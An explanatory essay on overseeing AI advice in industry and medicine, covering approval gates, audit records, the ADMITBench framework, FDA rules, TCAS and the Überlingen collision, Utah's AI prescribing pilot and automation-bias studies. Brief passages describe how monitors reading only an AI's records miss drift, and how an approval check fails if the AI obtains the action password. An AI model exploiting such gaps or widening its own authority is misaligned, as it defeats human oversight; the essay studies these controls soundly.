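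In guidance from December 2025, CISA and partners including Australia's Cyber Security Centre say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself and that it can invent plausible information that misleads operators. The agencies expect plants to use language models mostly in their business systems, perhaps on data exported from the plant, and to use simpler predictive models closer to the machinery.

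The advice does not rule out the adviser in the hypothetical reactor case, because the shift engineer makes the decision. But the second reason still applies, since a made-up diagnosis could lead the engineer to take the wrong action.

Much of the guidance recommends the same kind of protection as Tan and as Bloomfield and Rushby. Before adopting AI, a plant should consider whether an established technology already meets the need. It should set thresholds for performance and safety, and return to non-AI systems when the AI system falls below them. Every process that uses AI needs a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. Plants should also add the new ways AI can fail to their safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace the system. These precautions would still be necessary with better models, because operators must be able to run the plant when the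 AI system is down.

The agencies also advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and they expect operators to supply context and catch errors. Where an AI system updates the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. So they treat gates as a way to decide when a person must act, as well as a way to stop bad outputs. Their guidance is voluntary and doesn't measure how well any of these precautions work.

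In the invented plant, engineers could put a gate between the adviser and the control-room screen. It would block any action missing from the plant's written procedures. It would also block any diagnosis that depended on a suspect meter, unless a second instrument supported it. Operators would then see a plain message giving the reason, followed by the standard procedure for a rising temperature. The gate would take a fraction of a second, so it would suit an emergency better than a second reviewer. But it could not check whether cutting the feed was the right response at that moment.

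### When the rule is wrong

A gate can work perfectly and still let a dangerous result through if its rule leaves something out. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements; the faults were in the requirements themselves. They cite the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS flight-control software could push the nose down when a single sensor was faulty. The safety requirements did not address that hazard, so software that met them could still bring down the aircraft. They conclude that finding hazards and writing good requirements still take human skill and experience.

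Tan gives a formula for when a gate improves on the existing process. Let P be the share of cases in which the gate admits the AI system's result, and q the error rate the existing process would have had on those cases. Let η (eta) be the share of admitted results that break the formal version of the requirement, and γ (gamma) the share that satisfy it but not the real requirement. The share of good results then rises by at least P × (q − η − γ). The formula assumes that the same kind of task recurs and that a fallback handles the rejected cases as well as the existing process would have.

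Suppose a gate with a sound checking program admits 80 per cent of results, and engineers would have made errors in 5 per cent of those cases. Because the program is sound, η is zero. Let γ be the share of admitted results in which the rule misses a real fault. If γ is 2 per cent, the share of good results rises by 0.8 × (5 − 2), or 2.4 percentage points. If γ is 7 per cent, the share falls by 1.6 points, even though every admitted result satisfies the rule. An office can test its checking program thoroughly and still have little idea of γ, which Tan says may be impossible to estimate exactly.

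A gate that looks only at the system's own data cannot detect some errors. Li and colleagues give the example of a false reference in a scientific paper. The reference's title, authors and journal can all look right, and only a literature search will show that the cited work doesn't exist. They prove a general version for systems that may have drifted from their goals. If two situations leave identical records, a monitor that reads only the record must give the same result for both, and adding more such monitors does not help. In the invented reactor case, a drifting thermometer and a real rise in temperature might produce the same readings. A gate could tell them apart only with information from elsewhere, such as a second thermometer or a person sent to look at the pump.

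Much engineering judgement cannot be written as formal rules. No rule can confirm that a list of hazards is complete, because anyone who could write that rule would already know all the hazards. Even in Tan's study, which was designed to show gates at work, ten of the 17 units depended on a person's judgement, including the approval of the acceptance criteria. Li and colleagues argue that organisations can automate routine checks, but people must still authorise and revise the standards behind them. An organisation that relies on gates therefore needs a competent person to answer for the rules, even if nobody signs each output.

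Gates can also change what the remaining reviewers look at. Tan warns that when an office limits reviewers to questions the gate does not cover, nobody checks whatever falls outside both the gate's tests and the reviewers' instructions. Suppose the invented plant's gate tests the sensors and the list of permitted actions, and the managers ask the shift engineer to judge only whether this is the right moment to cut the feed. If the real cause is a fouled cooling jacket, which removes less heat even at full water flow, there may be no one responsible for finding it.

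## The view that each output must carry a record others can check

Some researchers want every piece of AI advice to come with a structured record of what the system proposed, on what grounds and under whose authority, so that reviewers and gates can check it. If an AI adviser displays only "cut the feed", the shift engineer can't examine the grounds for that advice and a gate has nothing to test.

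The strongest argument for attaching a record to each output is that several people need the same account at different times. An engineer deciding whether to cut the feed needs it within minutes. An auditor needs it months later, perhaps to see how often engineers accepted advice that relied on faulty meters. After an accident, an investigator needs it to work out why the feed stayed on. Without a record, the auditor and the investigator depend on people's memories, which tend to change once they know how a decision turned out.

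*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented bank. A customer follows an AI assistant's guidance and later learns that the recommended mortgage was unsuitable. The bank then has to find out which version of the model was running, what instructions it had and who approved its release. In many organisations, that information is scattered across software logs, configuration files and emails. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) deals with AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Drawing on accident investigation in aviation and other safety-critical fields, it concludes that investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used.

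European law already provides for parts of such a record. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetimes, and requires their providers to keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. The EU has postponed the logging and documentation duties, among others, until at least December 2027.

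However, the engineer, the auditor and the investigator need somewhat different information. An investigator may want every reading from the previous hour, which would overwhelm an engineer who has three minutes. Fuller logs may also hold more user data, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that logging such data threatens privacy even when organisations replace names with codes. A sensible compromise is a single record that starts with the facts needed for the decision and keeps the rest available after them.

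### How ADMITBench judges a proposed action

ADMITBench, the framework by Misra and colleagues, uses a record of this kind to judge the proposed action instead of the wording of the answer. Each action record contains at least eight parts:

1. the proposed action and its settings
2. the diagnosis
3. the evidence, with an identifier for each source
4. the checks performed
5. the system's authority and how the plant has deployed it
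6. its confidence or uncertainty
7. whether operators can reverse the action, and what they can fall back on
8. the details an auditor needs to trace the advice to its sources.

Whether a recommendation is acceptable depends on the authority the plant has granted the system. At level A0, advisory, a system may explain, set priorities, recommend checks and suggest calling someone more senior, but may not give instructions to change the plant. At A1, supervised, it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve, once the procedure's preconditions are met. At A2, constrained autonomous, it may propose actions from a predefined set, within fixed operating limits. The adviser in the invented reactor case proposes cutting the feed and waits for the engineer, so it needs A1 authority. A plant can narrow a system's authority during an incident, for example when sensors become unreliable,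 but the system cannot use the emergency as grounds to widen its own authority.

A program then tests the record at five gates, using a plant profile that engineers have written. The profile describes the plant's equipment, hazards and procedures, along with the cases to test.

| Gate | Subject | Question |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Integrity of the record | Is the record complete, valid and compatible with the plant profile? |
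| T1 | Evidence and plant state | Does the decision rest on evidence that is available, valid and consistent with the state of the plant? |
| T2 | Hazard and cause | Does the record address the relevant hazard well enough to justify the action, or else pass the decision upwards? |
| T3 | Admissibility | Is the action permissible for this system, given the plant's state, the procedure and the evidence? |
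| T4 | Physical consequences | Does the action avoid unacceptable consequences over the period that the plant profile sets? |

The adviser cannot shorten the period at T4, so it cannot pass T4 by ignoring later harm. Two further tiers cannot reject an action. T5 ranks the usefulness of actions that have passed every gate, and T6 preserves what an auditor needs to reconstruct the verdict.

If a record fails any gate, ADMITBench records "None" instead of a score and excludes the action from the ranking. Records that pass receive a total score, in which evidence and hazard understanding count for 15 per cent each, admissibility for 20, physical consequences for 30 and usefulness for 20. If failures were scored the same way, an action that broke the plant's procedure could lose all 20 points for admissibility, still reach 80 with full marks elsewhere, and rank above a permitted action that earned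 75 per cent on everything. A low score would wrongly imply that a good explanation or a useful result could make up for a forbidden action, and even a zero would leave the action in the ranking.

Separating the diagnosis from the action gives four possible results:

| | Inadmissible action | Admissible action |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct diagnosis** | Hidden failure: the system finds the fault but proposes something unsafe or forbidden | Desired recovery |
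| **Wrong or incomplete diagnosis** | Full failure | Safe containment: the system recommends holding, verifying or calling for help |

A test that scores only the diagnosis would give full credit to the hidden failure and none to safe containment, even though safe containment is the better result for an operator.

ADMITBench has two plant profiles so far, one for a stirred reactor with a cooling jacket and one for a distillation column. The same project produced both. As with Tan's gates, a dangerous action can pass if the engineers who write a profile forget a hazard.

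The white paper compares no models, but two of its authors have since tested the gates on a simulated plant. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) had four language models respond to 20 scenarios with one or more faults. Without any intervention, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. With Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, it stopped in 13 when the only check was whether the plant could carry out the model's actions. It stopped in 15 when another language model judged the actions, and in 7 with the gates. The other three models had between 5 and 8 stops with some form of validation in place.

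These results support Misra and colleagues' decision to use fixed rules for the gates, at least with a weak model. But the models acted on the simulated plant directly, so the experiment cannot show whether a record helps an engineer decide. Fewer stops also do not necessarily mean a safer plant, because a stop may mean the emergency system worked as intended.

### The record for the warming reactor

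The following record is for the reactor case, and both the case and the figures are invented. It uses the eight parts from ADMITBench and adds two rows, because those parts do not explicitly require a rule for declining to advise or the name of the person who decides.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Close the feed valve fully. This proposal lapses after three minutes. |
| Diagnosis | Loss of cooling-water flow, probably from a failing pump |
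| Evidence | Vessel at 78°C (normally 70°C) and rising by 2°C a minute. Pump current 30 per cent below normal. Water leaving the jacket 9°C warmer than normal. Cooling-water flow 45 per cent below normal, but the meter is suspect and the diagnosis does not rely on it. |
| Checks | The second thermometer agrees to within 1°C. Not checked: strength of the feed, fouling of the jacket. |
| Authority | A1, supervised. The written procedure permits closing the feed valve once a second thermometer confirms the rise. |
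| Confidence | *To be completed* |
| Reversal and fallback | Operators can reopen the valve after the vessel has cooled. The separate emergency shutdown acts at 90°C. |
| Traceability | Versions of the adviser and plant profile, instrument numbers, and the time of each reading |
| Abstention rule | *To be completed* |
| Approver | *To be completed* |

The record lets the engineer disagree with a particular step. Suppose the real fault is a fouled jacket. In the similar simulated reactor of *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), fouling makes the control system keep opening the cooling valve until it is fully open. A failing pump would also make a control system open the valve, so the valve's position cannot distinguish the two faults. Water flow would be high with a fouled jacket and low with a failing pump, but the flow meter is suspect.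 The diagnosis therefore depends heavily on the pump current, and an engineer who knows that the current gauge has also been misbehaving has a good reason to reject the diagnosis.

The engineer can question the action separately. When cooling reaches its limit in the *Tutorial*'s reactor, the remedy is to lower the feed rate, but this adviser recommends stopping the feed completely. The record gives no reason why a smaller reduction would not be enough. It also shows that nobody has checked the strength of the feed, which someone may be able to do quickly.

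If the adviser had cited only the suspect flow meter, the record would have failed at T1, even if the pump was failing. T4 requires a prediction of what happens after the valve closes. Suppose a simulation shows the vessel warming another 4°C before cooling. If the engineer agrees at once, the temperature will peak at 82°C. If the engineer takes four minutes, the vessel will already be at 86°C and will peak at 90°C, which triggers the emergency shutdown. The same proposal could pass at first and fail four minutes later. The three-minute limit leaves a small margin, though a reaction that speeds up as it warms could eliminate it.

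A record with a time limit also needs a plan for when the limit passes. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested on simulated equipment, in which a safety fallback takes over if the AI agents find no acceptable plan in time. In the invented plant, the emergency shutdown is that fallback.

### The US test for medical software

US law already ties an exemption from device regulation to whether doctors can review the basis of software's advice. The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and software must meet four conditions to qualify:

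- it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring equipment
- it works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines
- it supports a professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition
- it enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently.

Software that fails a condition can still reach the market, but the FDA regulates it as a device. A clinician's ability to check the advice therefore replaces some of the FDA's checks.

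In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians enough to judge whether the advice suits their own patients. It says they should describe the software's purpose, inputs and validation, the data behind it, and any patient groups for whom its performance is untested or highly variable. The agency also warns against information overload and recommends putting the facts most relevant to the decision first.

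One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and they disclose its purpose and a summary of its performance. It still fails the fourth condition because clinicians cannot tell which information it took from the patient's record, whether the developers kept their training and validation data separate, or which factors most influenced the recommendation. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure passes because it shows which guidelines it follows, how the patient's details match them, and whether any expected information was missing, so a doctor can follow how it produced the list for an individual patient.

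The agency relaxed two of its earlier positions. In 2022, it said that software should offer a list of options, and that a single specific recommendation would make it a device. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may suggest one particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider. According to the law firm Covington, the guidance does not explain how developers should decide whether only one option is appropriate. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that the agency has not accepted that such software meets the legal condition, and could later decide to enforce the rules.

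The other change concerns algorithms, whose logic or methods the earlier guidance recommended that developers describe. A description of the general approach may now be enough, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). This helps developers of language models, whose logic nobody can write out as a set of steps. But a doctor who learns only that a program uses machine learning knows almost nothing about why it chose a particular antibiotic for a patient, so the information about the individual patient becomes more important.

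The FDA kept its restriction on urgent decisions but moved it from the third condition to the fourth, which covers independent review. Covington observes that the overall approach is unchanged and that the agency still has not defined "time-critical". Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single paper from 2004. The criticism of the citation is fair, but it is a weak reason to doubt the bias, which later research has also described.

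The medical equivalent of the reactor adviser would fail the first condition because it analyses continuous sensor readings, and the fourth because its advice is urgent. The law does not apply to chemical plants, but its approach could. A plant can rely more on the record when an engineer has time to review the evidence, but if there is little time, somebody needs to have tested the adviser thoroughly beforehand.

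### When nobody reads the record

Records can easily become a formality. Engineers in a hurry may paste the same text into every field, and auditors may never open the files. The Hyatt Regency drawings were stamped, which is also a kind of record, even though nobody had done the calculation. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a busy system can generate millions of entries. They also call for research on how auditors use such records and whether having them changes anyone's behaviour, so the benefits remain largely unproven.

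Supporters reply that a program can check many of the fields before anyone acts on the advice. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for AI systems that need human approval before doing something irreversible, such as publishing an article. Because a log entry that reads "Alice approved" does not establish what Alice saw or which rules were in force, the design stores her approval with a code calculated from the exact document she reviewed. If anyone alters the document afterwards, the code no longer matches. A separate program holds the only password for the action and carries it out only if the approval matches the document, the rules and the steps the AI system actually took.

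In a test on 999 artificial workflows, the part of the design that looks for missing or misplaced approvals made no mistakes, but the test did not involve a working office. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a valid record does not show that the approver decided correctly. The method also fails if the AI system can obtain the password. In the invented plant, the method could stop the control system from acting on a proposal that had changed since the engineer approved it, but it couldn't stop someone from closing a valve by hand.

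Records can also reveal patterns that nobody would notice by reading them one at a time. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed the records of 236,532 translated passages from a tool for Wikipedia articles to test a rule that would skip human review for short passages that seemed low-risk. The rule avoided a further 8.2 per cent of reviews, but in about 63 per cent of those cases the result differed from the human editor's decision. With these records, an organisation could trace the extra disagreement to this rule, withdraw it and keep its other shortcuts.

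Programs can check evidence in a similar way. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system that decides whether people are eligible under legislation. Each conclusion cites a document, a section and a direct quotation, and a program looks up the citation in the source. If the system's language model gives no valid citation, the program searches for a passage with a similar meaning, which is weaker evidence because the model may never have used that passage. A language model's own explanation is harder to check than a citation, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

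For the reactor record, a program could confirm in less than a second that each instrument exists, that its reading is recent and matches the plant's own data, and that the flow meter's suspect flag has carried over. It could also reject blank fields and expired proposals. But if it checked only the evidence the adviser cited, it would not notice a missing reading that pointed to a different fault. The plant could reduce this risk by having its own systems fill in a fixed set of readings for every temperature alarm, whether or not the adviser mentions them. The engineer would still have to judge what the readings mean, and experiments would have to test whether people make that judgement better with the evidence in front of them.

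## The view that approval should be relaxed where it does harm

Requiring a person to approve every piece of AI advice delays action and lets that person reject correct advice. Some regulators and companies would therefore loosen the requirement wherever it does more harm than good.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. An approver catches half of the wrong ones but also rejects 3 per cent of the 980 correct ones, or about 29. If every rejection of correct advice leads to a mistake, these 29 and the 10 errors the approver missed make 39 mistakes, up from 20 without approval. To avoid adding mistakes, the approver could reject at most ten correct recommendations, about 1 per cent. As the system improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to reject by accident. However, this calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If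 wrong advice can kill someone and a needless rejection only stops production for an hour, approval may be worthwhile even though it nearly doubles the number of mistakes.

Approval also takes up skilled people's time. A doctor who spends two minutes approving each of 10,000 routine prescriptions loses 333 hours, about eight working weeks, that could have gone to other patients. In an emergency, the delay can be fatal, a problem aviation regulators have dealt with for decades.

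### Collision warnings in aircraft

Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft. It uses fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the question of whether a person should weigh the advice before acting is the same.

TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until each one's closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory when that time falls below 48 seconds, and the pilots should look for the other aircraft without changing course. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the designers assumed that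 pilots would respond within five seconds, without first consulting air traffic control.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The official German inquiry, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), describes a lone controller in Zurich working at two screens during maintenance by technicians. The maintenance had disabled his visual conflict warning and main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger two minutes before the collision could not reach him.

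Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued an advisory for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out the instruction to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

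The controller's instruction was late, but the BFU found that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The FAA concludes that the aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The controller could not have known what TCAS had advised, and he missed the Boeing crew's report of their descent, which came 23 seconds after the advisory.

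The rules at the time allowed the crews to respond differently. International procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave priority to the controller. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan in January 2001, when a controller confused two flight numbers and a Boeing 747 crew followed his instruction instead of the one from TCAS. The last-second dive seriously injured nine people.

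ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, strengthened its procedures from November 2003. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots still fly the manoeuvre but no longer decide whether the advice is good.

Such a rule is acceptable partly because TCAS has a narrow task. A resolution advisory concerns only climbing and descending, and only when a collision may be seconds away. The permission to depart from a controller's instructions is also narrow. In *ACAS Bulletin 22*, a safety bulletin from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, Drozdowski criticises pilots who ignored controllers after receiving only a traffic advisory.

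Regulators also had long experience with TCAS. All US commercial aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats carried it by 1990, and evaluations in the United States, Europe and Japan led to revised versions in 1993 and 1997. TCAS can reverse its instructions if a crew does the opposite of what it advised, but the programmed conditions for a reversal were too narrow to cover the encounter over Überlingen. Engineers widened those conditions in 2008, years after pilots had lost most of their freedom to overrule the system.

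Finally, pilots have no time for a useful review. The Tupolev crew's discussion took about seven of the last 35 seconds, and the BFU considered that a pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS does.

The adviser in the invented reactor case does not meet these conditions. It diagnoses many possible faults, nobody has tested it for years, and the engineer has minutes to decide and may have information it lacks, such as that a gauge has been unreliable. The plant's separate emergency shutdown is closer to TCAS, because its task is narrow and nobody expects it to wait for approval.

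### Whether people improve on a better adviser

The claim that approvers add errors depends on how well people and AI perform together compared with either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as an approver does.

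They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual scores. A value of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which one that was:

| Comparison with the better of the two alone | Average effect (g) |
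|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| The person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| Tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Tasks of creating something | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the pattern. People sorting fake hotel reviews from real ones were right 55 per cent of the time on their own, and the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. When people worked with the AI and had the final say, accuracy was 69 per cent, worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time on their own, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

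These experiments are now old, and few involved generative AI. The same researchers have since built an automated analysis of newer studies, all of which used generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). Its October 2026 results cover 1,955 effects from 420 papers and show a similar pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 effects, because few studies tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

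Other work suggests that the loss may be avoidable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the same experiments and found that the few that gave people feedback tended to show a gain from combining people and AI. Many approvers never learn whether the advice they rejected was right. In the 2026 analysis, results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies differed in other ways that could explain this.

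The evidence supports removing the approver in some cases, but only where somebody has measured the person and the system separately on the same work. Without those measurements, nobody can tell whether a plant's engineers resemble the people who judged hotel reviews or those who identified birds. The experiments also measure average performance, so an approver who lowered the average slightly but prevented the one error that would destroy the plant would be counted as a failure.

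### The Utah prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began testing relaxed approval in medicine. An app from Nolla Health examines photographs of a patient's face and a medical questionnaire, then chooses an acne treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state suspended its requirement for a licensed prescriber and that physician oversight loosens in three stages. A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued. For the next 400, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample, whereas HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes a monthly check of at least 10 per cent.

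After the first 100 patients, the app is therefore acting automatically and no longer giving advisory outputs.

The argument for the pilot is that many patients see no specialist at all. KDXU reports company figures showing that the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and that 11 counties have no dermatologist. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports the view of Nolla's chief medical adviser that dermatologists busy with basic acne could be treating melanoma instead. If so, some of the people harmed by requiring approval never appear in the app's records.

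The state has kept the risks low. The pilot covers adults with mild to moderate acne and a short list of creams and gels, and it excludes patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. The app refers a patient to a physician when its confidence is too low. The company must report adverse events within 24 hours and disclose how often the app agrees with the reviewing doctors, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the app's outputs, and makes clear that the state is not endorsing the technology.

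Doctors have been wary. The head of the American Medical Association told the Los Angeles Times that an AI system practising medicine alone should meet the same high standards as a person, and doubted that it could. An earlier Utah pilot uses software from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about that pilot. The state kept it but removed two drugs from it. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews in the acne pilot.

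### What 500 clean cases prove

Suppose the first 500 prescriptions cause no serious harm. By a standard approximation, if n similar, independent cases cause no harm, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n. The last column of the table below gives the chance of seeing no harm if the app harms one patient in 1,000.

| Cases without harm | Upper limit on the rate of harm | Chance of a clean record at a true rate of 1 in 1,000 |
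|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | Almost zero |

The first 100 cases are still useful for finding common faults. An error that affects one prescription in 20 would almost certainly show up. But a clean record when doctors stop reviewing every case would reveal little about rare reactions, and neither would the later sampling. If one prescription in 1,000 were harmful and doctors checked one in ten, they would come across a harmful one about once in every 10,000 issued. Patient reports would probably reveal the problem sooner.

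The limit also assumes that reviewers notice every harm, including one that appears weeks later. Nolla says it also tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports agreement with doctors in over 96 per cent of cases in the company's internal tests. But agreement with doctors does not show that patients had good outcomes, and the disagreement in up to 4 per cent of cases could include a harm that affects one patient in 1,000.

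Weak evidence may be enough for acne creams, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. It would not be enough for a drug that could damage the liver or for a chemical reactor. A plant that loses cooling twice a year would need 150 years to collect the 300 error-free cases needed to show an error rate below 1 per cent. Most of its evidence would have to come from a simulator, and the reliability of that evidence would depend on how accurate the simulator was.

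### When the other views could accept less approval

Supporters of requiring a named professional's approval could accept relaxed approval if a competent person approved the arrangement beforehand and remained answerable for it. That person would decide which actions may go ahead without individual approval, and could withdraw the permission. The Utah pilot only partly meets these conditions. The company is liable for harm, but each prescription carries a clinician's name even when no clinician has written it, according to HealthDay. In those cases, the name suggests that a clinician has checked the prescription when none has.

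People who prefer approval gates would ask for a fixed list of permitted actions and a tested rule that sends every other case to a person. The number of trials would have to rise with the potential harm, so 500 might be enough for a skin cream but not for a reactor. They would also want the permission to lapse whenever the developers changed the model significantly.

Those who rely on records could accept review afterwards instead of approval beforehand, provided the reviewer could suspend the system. The organisation would also need to record every case where a person overruled the advice, and what happened next. Otherwise it could not tell whether its approvers were preventing mistakes or adding them.

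In the invented plant, if a second thermometer confirmed the rise in temperature, managers could let the operator at the control panel close the feed valve on the adviser's recommendation without waiting for the shift engineer. The engineer responsible for the process would approve this permission after simulator trials and review each use within a day. The emergency shutdown would stay in place. The plant would have no reason to skip approval when an AI system checks the design of a new beam, because the engineer has days to review the result and a mistake could stay hidden for years.

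## Do reviewers catch wrong advice, and does supporting evidence help?

A reviewer makes AI advice safer only by rejecting it when it is wrong. To test whether people do this, researchers have given wrong advice to doctors, medical students, pilots and members of the public. Many followed it, including experienced professionals and people who knew the advice could be wrong. Supporting evidence sometimes helps, depending on what the evidence is and how much work it takes to check.

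### How often reviewers miss errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They rated each scan on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting mammograms. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

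| Radiologists' experience | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. The table doesn't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the experiment had no comparison with radiologists working without AI, as the news site Diagnostic Imaging reported. Part of the gap may come from correct suggestions raising accuracy.

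Training does not prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the difference on those cases was about twice as large. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that the trial included no untrained doctors, so it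 cannot show whether the course reduced the effect.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a newer trial with a similar design, using 72 trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Doctors who saw the AI's recommendations along with information about its accuracy, including a rating for each case, scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. The true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

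People also miss problems because the system has not flagged them. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. Like the Ohio grid operators in 2003, they seem to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong.

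People follow wrong advice from human experts as well as from AI systems. Sánchez cites another experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A plant that replaced its AI adviser with a respected consultant would still need a way to catch wrong advice.

### Shared mistakes and unrealistic error rates

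A reviewer who agrees with wrong advice may have reached the same conclusion alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) could estimate how often this happens because they studied the AI system's own errors and recorded its suggestions even when doctors could not see them. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant and some without. The doctors could give up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it.

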